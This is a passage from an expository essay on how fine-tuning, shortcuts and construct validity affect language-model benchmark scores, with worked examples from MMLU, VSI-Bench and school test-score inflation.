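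Evaluators therefore fine-tune the model on similar tasks to estimate the upper limit of what it could do. This estimate can still be too low, since better data or longer training might raise the score. It can also be too high if the model has learned shortcuts, but overestimating is usually the safer error in this setting.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used equal fine-tuning for a different purpose, to compare models fairly. They divided 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

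Newer models often have larger training runs, so a simple comparison of average scores would be unfair. The researchers allowed for this by fitting the equation

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. *C* is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion, used about 8.4 × 10²³, so they have similar values of *C* in the equation despite their difference in size.

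The threshold *c* is the value of log *C* at which models start to do better than guessing. The "max" sets the first term to zero below this threshold, and α is the accuracy gained for each unit of log *C* above it. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The last term, ε, is random variation.

Before any fine-tuning, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on MMLU's auxiliary training set of multiple-choice questions and, separately, on about 600,000 maths problems from two other collections. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to about half a point on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant. The result held when they moved the dividing date by a few months, and when they chose the best MMLU training settings for only the newer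 models.

The researchers also reproduced the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data and comparing them with the untouched originals. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, both leads almost disappeared.

### Was the advantage in knowledge or in the format?

The newer models might have had MMLU's test questions in their training data. To see whether the format itself gave them an advantage, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, into lettered multiple-choice tests like MMLU, with the same questions and answers. Testers normally score these two benchmarks by comparing the likelihoods of the full answers.

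| Gap between newer and older models at equal computation, in points | Likelihood of full answers | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the two gaps of more than 10 points, both in favour of the newer models, are statistically significant. If the newer models had known more of the answers, they should have led in the first column too. The reverse change, scoring MMLU by the likelihood of full answers, shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. So most of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from being better at answering with letters.

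The evidence is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU. The older models are very unlikely to have learned about all 57 of MMLU's subjects from its auxiliary set, which is drawn from other benchmarks, but they could have learned some mathematics from 600,000 maths problems. They may therefore have caught up on GSM8K because this much practice brings models to a similar level, whether or not they had similar mathematical ability before.

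Equal fine-tuning also worked less well on benchmarks that differed more from the fine-tuning data. It reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four, so the models had little practice answering with the later letters. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The newer models may also have had some real advantage that practice didn't remove.

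Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples also reduced the pretraining compute that the older models needed to beat guessing on MMLU, from about 10²² operations (the scale of Pythia 6.9B) to about 6 × 10²⁰ (the scale of Pythia 410M). An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models may therefore be measurable in much smaller ones once they have been trained to take the test.

### Do the rankings agree?

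Someone choosing a model to fine-tune needs to know which one will do best afterwards. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) covers 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the official training split, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the resulting rankings with the zero-shot ones.

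They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank all the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of half the pairs of models, as unrelated rankings would. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ rose from 0.52 zero-shot to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agree on (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of models, so average agreement rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised τ only to 0.61.

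Some of the largest changes involved benchmarks that had seemed unusual. The average τ between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different amounts of preparation caused much of the disagreement.

They also used principal component analysis to look for underlying factors in 61 models' scores on 24 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The combination explained 70% of the variance in the zero-shot scores and 86% after fine-tuning. Each model's score on this combination rose with pretraining compute, so it may roughly measure how much the model had learned before fine-tuning.

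### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training split, and the choice of a substitute can strongly affect the results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned copies of the same small maths model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four datasets. The copies' MATH500 scores differed by more than 16 points. Giving every model the same training therefore makes a comparison fair only in a limited sense, because other data might help some models more than others.

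Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first practises on one example with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, making 32 attempts at each, and training rewards the attempts that give the most common answer. This works if correct attempts tend to agree and mistakes vary. When the researchers skipped the first step on the clinical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because this made its attempts agree almost every time.

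With the first step included, the scores depended much less on the choice of data. Choosing a different first example changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. To check whether the models were overfitting to the test questions, the researchers trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, where models scored almost as well. In one comparison on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, while supervised fine-tuning on the large maths collections took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different and a majority vote may not count them as the same answer.

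Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same two-step training, the lead almost disappeared. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. Similarly, on MATH500, a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning had led the Llama model from the start of this section by 49.4 points, but led by only 5.8 after both had the extra training.

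Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. This is plausible for a model that starts at 0.6%. But many of the fine-tuned versions had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the base model caught up only after it was too. The result shows that a little reinforcement learning can produce most of the gain, but not that the gain was only familiarity. Rewarding the most common answer can make a model reliable on problems it previously solved only some of the time, which is a useful improvement.

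Some of the narrowing may also come from different test conditions. The fine-tuned Llama version's score fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra training, perhaps because Wang and Heckel tested it with different settings. That drop accounts for 3.7 of the roughly 44 points by which its lead shrank.

### What if every model learns the same shortcut?

Equal fine-tuning can make a comparison fairer without making the scores more accurate. Suppose three models properly solve 50%, 20% and 10% of the items in the toy benchmark with the cue, and only the weakest has already learned the cue from similar training data. Equal fine-tuning then teaches the cue to the other two and changes nothing else.

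| Items properly solved | Zero-shot score | Score after equal fine-tuning | Score on a test without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 79.2 | 60.0 |
| 10%, already knows the cue | 76.6 | 76.6 | 55.0 |

The zero-shot ranking puts the weakest of the three models first. Fine-tuning all three equally corrects the order, but it also makes every score too high and shrinks the gap between the two stronger models from 15 points to 7.8. Equal fine-tuning is therefore a good way to find out which model is best, but removing the cue is a better way to measure how good each one is.

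The ranking is correct here because all three models use the cue equally well. If one model learned the cue more easily, the order after fine-tuning could be wrong too. Train-before-test does not detect this, so testers would still need partial-input baselines or a control benchmark.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings after fine-tuning reflect more than shortcuts. They measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific abstracts written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking by this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78). Predicting new text doesn't depend on a particular benchmark's shortcuts. But larger models tend to be better both at predicting text and at learning a dataset, whether through the target ability or through shortcuts,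 so the agreement doesn't establish what the fine-tuned scores measure.

### If the rankings agree, do the benchmarks measure different abilities?

The 24 benchmarks cover subjects including mathematics, medicine, grammar and common sense. If they all rank models in almost the same way, they may not be measuring separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues welcome the agreement because a ranking on one benchmark then predicts rankings on others. But a good set of tests should also reveal differences between abilities, and fine-tuning might hide some of them.

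The single dominant factor has two likely explanations. Models may differ mainly in how much they learned during pretraining, which helps with almost everything. Or fine-tuning on each benchmark may turn all 24 into tests of how well a model learns a dataset from examples. Agreement between MNLI and WinoGrande, for example, rose from 0.49 to 0.84. This fits both explanations, since the two tasks share some demands and models can learn patterns from either training split.

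The range of model sizes also explains much of the agreement. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so almost any reasonable test would rank many of them in the same order. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups of similarly sized models.

| Parameters, in billions | Average τ, zero-shot | Average τ, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
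| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement rises in every group, but a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put only 64% of model pairs in the same order. People choosing a model often have fixed memory and compute, so they compare models of about the same size. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rankings on one benchmark are a poor guide to rankings on another, even after equal fine-tuning. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because similar models have similar scores and small errors can reverse their order. Some may also come from differences in ability that a variety of benchmarks should reveal.

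The choice of benchmarks may have made the agreement look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning. Excluding a test on which training fails is reasonable, but it leaves the benchmarks where the method was most likely to work.

Fine-tuning can also hide real differences between models. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and tested whether each model gave grammatical strings higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, models of all sizes performed similarly. When the same examples were only in the prompt, results varied widely, and larger models did better. Natural tasks are harder, and in the MMLU experiment models with more pretraining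 still scored higher after fine-tuning. But users often rely on a model to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and scores after fine-tuning may reflect little of that ability.

### Limits of access and size

Train-before-test requires access to a model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. Many developers of leading models offer neither for their best models, so outsiders cannot evaluate those models this way. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and hope that this kind of evaluation will encourage them to make fine-tuning easier. Even if they did, testers would have to trust that the service trained each model equivalently.

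Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recommend that new benchmarks include training data. That would make it easier to prepare models equally, but it would also give developers another split to train on before release. The advice makes sense if such training is impossible to prevent, as they assume. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

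None of the three studies tested the strongest current models, and the largest model they used had 70 billion parameters. The strongest models have already had extensive training on questions, instructions and tools, so a little more training on a familiar format may hardly change their scores. Equal fine-tuning could even make these models worse if the training examples are poorer than the answers they already give. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, four 7-billion-parameter models and the Qwen 2 models lost accuracy until the researchers reduced the size of the training steps.

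### Performance, potential and gain

The disagreement about fine-tuned scores is easier to resolve if we separate a model's performance as released from its potential, meaning its score after a stated amount of preparation. Performance as released matters to someone who will use the model without changing it. For this user, being unable to follow the required format is a real failure, even if a little training would fix it. Potential matters to safety evaluators and to a company that plans to fine-tune the model. It depends on the training data, the method and the budget, so any report of it should give all three.

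The third quantity, the gain, is potential minus performance as released. It is the hardest to interpret because it combines the effects of learning the format, learning shortcuts and improving the target ability.

| Model and benchmark | As released | After preparation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, on MATH500 | 0.6 | 40.5 | +39.9 |
| The same model after earlier reinforcement learning, on MATH500 | 50.0 | 46.3 | −3.7 |
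| Gemma-3-1B on MIMIC-CDM | 21.9 | 42.3 | +20.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | 36.7 | 57.1 | +20.4 |

The two Llama rows show that a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The base model gained almost 40 points because it started near zero, but it still finished behind the other version.

Gemma-3-1B and LLaVA-Video-7B gained exactly the same amount, but Gemma-3-1B's gain is probably much better evidence that the original score was too low. LLaVA-Video-7B trained on thousands of labelled questions and gained almost as much without the video, so shortcuts could explain much of its gain. Gemma-3-1B had only four labelled cases. It also couldn't have gained by favouring the most common diagnosis. Wang and Heckel calculated accuracy separately for each of the four conditions and averaged the results, so always giving the same diagnosis would score 25%.

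## How can a benchmark be built so that its score supports a claim about ability?

Distinguishing the equal gains of Gemma-3-1B and LLaVA-Video-7B required further evidence, and a benchmark's designers could collect much of that kind of evidence before release. Psychologists worked out what to collect decades ago, because they too wanted to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct. In their invented example, students' scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. To say that the test measures proneness to anxiety is to claim more than that it predicts sweating, since it might measure academic ambition instead. But the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with friends'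 ratings of tenseness (0.45), and hardly at all with social class or career plans. We would expect this pattern from a test of anxiety but not from a test of ambition.

A benchmark's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that ability. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. The same GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence of skill at school word problems but poor evidence of logical reasoning. Messick also wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

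Messick describes two ways an interpretation of test scores can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or the scores may depend on something irrelevant to it. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history test is full of hard vocabulary. Irrelevant easiness makes them too high, as when the items contain clues or some readers already know the passage. A model's score can likewise be too low because it can't produce the answer format, or too high because it has learned a shortcut. Fine-tuning on a training split can remove the irrelevant difficulty and add irrelevant easiness at the same time.

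### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What a tester would show | Effect of fine-tuning on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items are a fair sample of what the ability covers | Little, since the items stay the same |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Weakens it, since a model may improve on this test alone |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities, even tests with the same format | Weakens it, since skill at the format or dataset becomes a rival explanation |
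| External outcomes | Scores predict results outside testing, such as performance at work | Weakens it, since the prediction may rest on models that hadn't trained on the split |

Messick uses "external" more broadly, to cover convergent and discriminant evidence as well as links to practical outcomes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classifies those links under criterion validity, which includes whether a score predicts performance in real deployments.

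The last row matters most in practice. Suppose that, among models that never trained on a customer-service benchmark's training split, those that score 10 points higher usually resolve 8 more real requests out of every 100. A company might expect a 20-point gain to mean 16 more resolved requests per 100. But if the model gained those points by training on the split, that relationship may no longer hold, and the company could see anything from no improvement to the full 16.

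Designers often provide little of this evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

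Bean and colleagues point out that people who write no-calculator exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses those questions won't show how a model copes with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, though they would add held-out items and reworded questions. They also want more clarity when people extend the score to a claim about logical reasoning.

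### Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence by itself

Convergent evidence looks easy to collect because many benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each with a concept such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or barely distinguishable scores, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

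The rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with those from knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Except for summarization, benchmarks with the same capability label agreed little more than benchmarks with different labels. Similar rankings on two reasoning benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that either measures reasoning in particular. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general factor, which also explains much of the agreement between rankings after equal fine-tuning.

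Part of the collection was sorted into three scoring formats: multiple-choice tests, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that a language model grades. In a regression that included both format and concept, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

They also found benchmarks that may not measure what they are meant to. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

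Messick suggests changing something and checking whether scores respond as the theory predicts, which may give more informative evidence than correlations do. For example, teaching a subject should raise scores on a test of it. Fine-tuning a model and then measuring it on a control benchmark is an experiment of this kind. It compares the same model before and after fine-tuning, so a general advantage of large models over small ones can't produce the result.

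### Coached tests and audit tests in schools

American school testing has provided a version of this experiment for decades. States test nearly all pupils in certain grades every year and use the results to judge schools, which gives teachers a reason to prepare pupils for that test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests only a sample, typically about 1,750 pupils for each state, grade and subject, and schools have little to gain by coaching for it. Both scores should rise if pupils become better readers, but a rise in state scores without a similar rise in NAEP scores suggests that pupils have mostly learned the state test.

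Fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, a national test. The researcher Koretz told Education Week (2008) that parents care whether their children can read, and that NAEP showed "the gains in the state test were bogus". *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* describes such a gap as test score inflation and reports considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

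The average gap is much smaller than Kentucky's. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. They estimate that state scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores per two-year period, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Earlier research had put the difference at 0.08. After adjustment for measurement error, changes on the two tests correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that improved on their own test usually improved on NAEP too.

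Coaching may not explain all of the difference. A state test may match what the state's schools teach more closely than NAEP does, so some of the extra gain may be real learning that NAEP doesn't measure. Reardon and colleagues also list cheating and the strategic selection of pupils as possible causes. A benchmark designer faces the same difficulty when the control covers slightly different material from the benchmark.

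Still, 0.05 standard deviations is tiny compared with the 64 points that a model gained on FANToM without clearly improving on OpenToM. Audit tests are probably even more necessary for models than for schools, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions in an afternoon, while teachers have limited time and pupils have other things to learn.

An audit can also be part of the main test. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a project to develop "self-monitoring" school tests that include audit questions. Researchers would compare gains on the audit questions with gains on the parts teachers can predict. VSI-Bench could include counting questions with evenly spread answers, with a separate score for them. Such questions work only while developers can't prepare for them as easily as for the rest of the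 test.

### Should there be a training split?

The oldest precaution is to leave out the training split. The Winograd Schema Challenge did this, and Linzen wanted other benchmarks to do the same. It keeps developers from fitting models to a benchmark's quirks through routine fine-tuning, but anyone who can produce similar items can still build a training set, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench using other rooms. It also leaves testers without a standard way to give every model equal practice, so models already trained on the format keep their advantage.

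A small practice set is a compromise. In the clinical experiment, four diagnosed cases prepared the models for the next stage of training, so a few examples may be enough to teach a format. The designer should choose examples that teach as little else as possible. For VSI-Bench's counting questions, ten examples with evenly spread answers, about objects that never appear in the test, would reveal much less than ten chosen at random, which would show how common the answer "2" is. But some models need far more practice. BERT was still improving on WinoGrande after 10,000 examples, so a small set wouldn't put it on equal terms with a model that learns from a handful. A developer can also use a language model to write thousands of items similar to the practice examples.

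A larger training split is safer if its items come from different templates, writers or sources than the test items. VQA-CP re-divides a collection of questions about images so that the common answers differ between the training and test parts. A model that learns the common answers in training therefore gets no help from them in the test. IFBench similarly tests kinds of instruction that its training set leaves out.

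Splitting a benchmark into training and test questions blocks a shortcut only if the shortcut learned from the training questions fails on the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried keeping all the questions about each VSI-Bench scene on the same side of the split. A text-only model gained 17.0 points from training on this split, compared with 17.9 when the questions were divided at random. Dishwashers are about 90 cm long in almost every kitchen, so a model that learns their length from one scene can use it in another. To block that shortcut, a designer would have to keep whole categories of object on one side of the split or include dishwashers that vary more in size.

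Using different templates or sources for training and testing also makes low scores harder to interpret. A model that fails on new templates may lack the ability, or it may fail because of unfamiliar wording that it would have learned from a few examples. Designers also need enough templates or sources for both splits, and each split then covers less of the ability, which weakens the evidence that the test represents it.

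ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, goes further by giving each test task its own rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. Developers may train on the public tasks, which teach the format and basic ideas such as symmetry and counting. The test tasks combine such ideas in new ways, so memorizing the rules of the public tasks shouldn't be enough.

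The weakness of this design is that the test rules may not be new to the model. Developers can generate large numbers of grid puzzles, and the more they generate, the more likely a test rule is to closely resemble one the model has practised. The benchmark's organizers reported in December 2024 that a version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on unpublished tasks within their cost limit, and 87.5% with much more computation. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks, as the rules allowed. Without a score for the same model before that training, outsiders could not tell how much the training had contributed. The organizers released a harder second version in 2025. Even if every task has a new rule, designers need scores from before and after training on the split, and a control.

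### Hidden and refreshed items

Keeping test items secret makes it hard to train on them, and replacing them regularly limits the damage if they leak. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continuously or drawing their items at random from a growing pool.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe why this becomes expensive. In their model, the power of item *j* to tell leading models apart is

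*d*ⱼ = φ(θⱼ − *c*)(1 − *z*ⱼ),

where θⱼ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the capability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, can't separate them. The last factor, *z*ⱼ, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far developers or their models have been able to prepare for the item. If *z*ⱼ is 0.6, even an item of ideal difficulty keeps only 40% of its power.

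As models improve, useful items have to become harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with difficulty. They argue that private producers will spend too little because they receive only part of a good benchmark's benefit to everyone. They recommend protected pools of items that change over time, with public procedures, independent governance and sustained public or quasi-public funding.

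But public procedures can also help a developer build a training set like the one for VSI-Bench, and new items made by an old method still contain the old shortcuts. Esposito and Zhang's own equation for a score allows for this by separating an error term that better items can shrink from a systematic bias, which includes both the effects of leakage and patterns peculiar to the benchmark. Replacing the items without changing how people make them reduces only the part of that bias that comes from leakage.

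Replacing a benchmark's items also makes its scores harder to compare over time. Reardon and colleagues found comparable scales for only 64% of the two-year periods they examined, because states had changed their tests in the others. A benchmark that replaces all its items each year has the same problem unless testers score some models on both the old and new versions.

### Grouped items and controls

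Groups of near-identical items make many shortcuts useless. VQA v2, another collection of questions about images, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the images and always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer for both, so it gets at most one right. Under group scoring, which gives credit only when both answers are right, the model scores zero.

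Such groups take more work to write, and one faulty item spoils the whole group. If 5% of items are faulty, as in WinoGrande's test set, and the faults are independent, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of pairs contain at least one faulty item. Designers also have to keep the groups together when they clean up the data, which WinoGrande's filter didn't do.

A control benchmark can reveal shortcuts that the designers never thought of. Spiesberger and colleagues advise testers to report a control from the same field alongside every target benchmark. They also advise choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance, which it did not do on the control in their own MuSR experiment.

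The control also has to be large. For a model that scores near 50%, a tester needs about 1,600 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. This figure assumes that the model's errors before and after training are independent. Using the same items both times usually reduces the number needed, but controls with 150 or 200 items can still miss gains that matter.

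The results from Desai and colleagues suggest using a control with a different scoring format. If a gain carries over from multiple-choice questions to written answers, practice with lettered options can't explain it. If it doesn't carry over, the change of format may be the reason, and a second control in the original format would help show whether it is. Both controls remain useful only while developers don't optimize for them, which is easier to ensure with a school test that few people prepare for than with a public benchmark.

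### Auditing a benchmark by training on its test set

Before releasing a benchmark, designers can look for shortcuts with the Test-set Stress-Test, which Brown and colleagues developed for benchmarks with images or video. They advise designers to "train on the test set", which means training a separate model as a probe and leaving it out of any comparison.

Researchers divided VSI-Bench's 5,130 test questions at random into five groups of 1,026. They fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four groups and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn, so the model never trained on a question before answering it. On multiple-choice questions, its score was the probability it gave to the right option. On numerical questions, it received partial credit for near misses.

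They then subtracted the same model's zero-shot score, also measured without video. The zero-shot score accounts for questions the model can answer from general knowledge, so the difference roughly measures what the model could learn from the test's own patterns.

| Text-only Qwen2-7B | Zero-shot | After training on the other groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
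| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding the scores.)

A blind test without training would have missed the most important difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench, which is how much training raises the score. Without training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, whose questions were selected to require images, and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two benchmarks looked about equally resistant to guessing. Training then added only 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

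The −0.7-point change on MMMU doesn't prove that the benchmark has no learnable shortcuts. When Brown and colleagues counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities, the change was +5.4 points. A stronger probe might detect more. Results can also vary between runs, and CV-Bench's gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points. A text-only probe can't detect a shortcut in the images, just as a baseline that sees only one sentence of each pair couldn't detect the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI.

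The five audit rounds for VSI-Bench took about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so designers could run the audit several times while still revising the questions.

### Removing the guessable questions

The audit also scores each question by how well the probe answered it without the images. Brown and colleagues use these scores to prune the benchmark. They remove a batch of the most guessable questions, retrain the probe on the rest, and repeat until they reach a limit on removals or no remaining question scores above a threshold.

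The retraining matters because removing one pattern can create another. Suppose the answers to 100 counting questions are "2" in 55 cases, "3" in 30 and something else in 15. If a designer removes 40 of the questions with the answer "2", then "3" is the right answer to 30 of the remaining 60. A model that always answers "3" would score 50%, close to the 55% that a model could get before by always answering "2".

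This approach comes from adversarial filtering, in which designers use models to make a dataset harder for models. SWAG and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of how a passage continues, were built by replacing machine-written wrong answers that a classifier could easily reject. AFLite, the method behind WinoGrande's filter, instead removes the whole items that classifiers trained on other parts of the data predict most reliably.

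AFLite's classifiers usually receive the complete item, so they may predict its answer correctly because it contains a shortcut or because it is a fair but easy question. Removing both kinds of item makes the test harder but not necessarily more valid. Brown and colleagues' probe receives only the text, which shouldn't be enough to answer a question about a video, so its success is a better reason to suspect an item. Even then, a question about a refrigerator's height could be a fair visual question that has a typical answer.

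They released a pruned version called VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made with hand-written filters for each question type instead of the automatic loop. To see whether either method did more than shrink the benchmark, they also removed the same number of questions at random. They measured how much seeing the video helped LLaVA-Video-7B after it was fine-tuned on questions like those in VSI-Bench.

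| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions left | Advantage from seeing the video, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| After random removal | about 2,360 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| After the automatic loop, run within each question type | about 2,360 | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| After hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

Random removal left the advantage almost unchanged, so the effect depended on which questions were removed. In another run, the loop ranked multiple-choice and numerical questions separately, without balancing the question types, and removed 19.5% of the benchmark. The advantage was still 12.4 points, hardly better than after random removal at that rate. On MMMU, pruning 100 questions also did no better than removing questions at random.

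The filters lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. They didn't eliminate the shortcuts, since fine-tuning still raised the score on the remaining questions by 11.7 points without video, compared with 17.4 with video. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on any refined version before releasing it, which they had not done for this one.

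Pruning raised the visual advantage from 12.4 to 16.7 percentage points but reduced the number of questions it represents, from about 636 of 5,130 to about 394 of 2,362. The filters removed 54% of the questions and about 38% of the visual advantage, so the remaining test has more visual signal per question but less in total.

Pruning can also weaken the content evidence. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new score covers a different mix of skills. There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues ran the loop with the language model and with their simpler statistical probe, and only 68 of the 1,132 questions removed in at least one run were removed in both. If designers can still edit a benchmark, rewriting questions or rebalancing the answers may be better than deleting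 questions.

### Reading a results table

Suppose that a new benchmark has 2,000 four-option questions about scientific diagrams, with a training split from the same source. Its designers report results for three models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on questions with their diagrams and another copy on questions without them. A separate control test has 1,000 questions about different diagrams, written by other people, and requires written answers. Guessing would score about 25% on the benchmark and almost 0% on the control.

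| Model | Full question, zero-shot | Full question, fine-tuned | No diagram, zero-shot | No diagram, fine-tuned | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 82 | 30 | 58 | 52 | 53 |
| B | 48 | 70 | 29 | 35 | 46 | 57 |
| C | 24 | 72 | 26 | 33 | 54 | 55 |

Model A leads on the full questions both before and after fine-tuning, but most of its gain probably came from patterns in the questions and answers. Its score rose by 27 points with the diagrams and 28 without them, and its control score hardly moved. To check whether model A uses those patterns even when it is given the diagram, the designers could alter some diagrams so that the right answer changes and see whether the model's answers change too.

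Model B gained less on the benchmark, 22 points, but only 6 of those points appeared when it was tested without the diagrams. Its control score rose by 11 points, which is well beyond the margin of error. Because the control also used a different answer format, this rise is good evidence that model B learned something about reading diagrams. The 11 points are also a better estimate than the 22 of the improvement to expect elsewhere.

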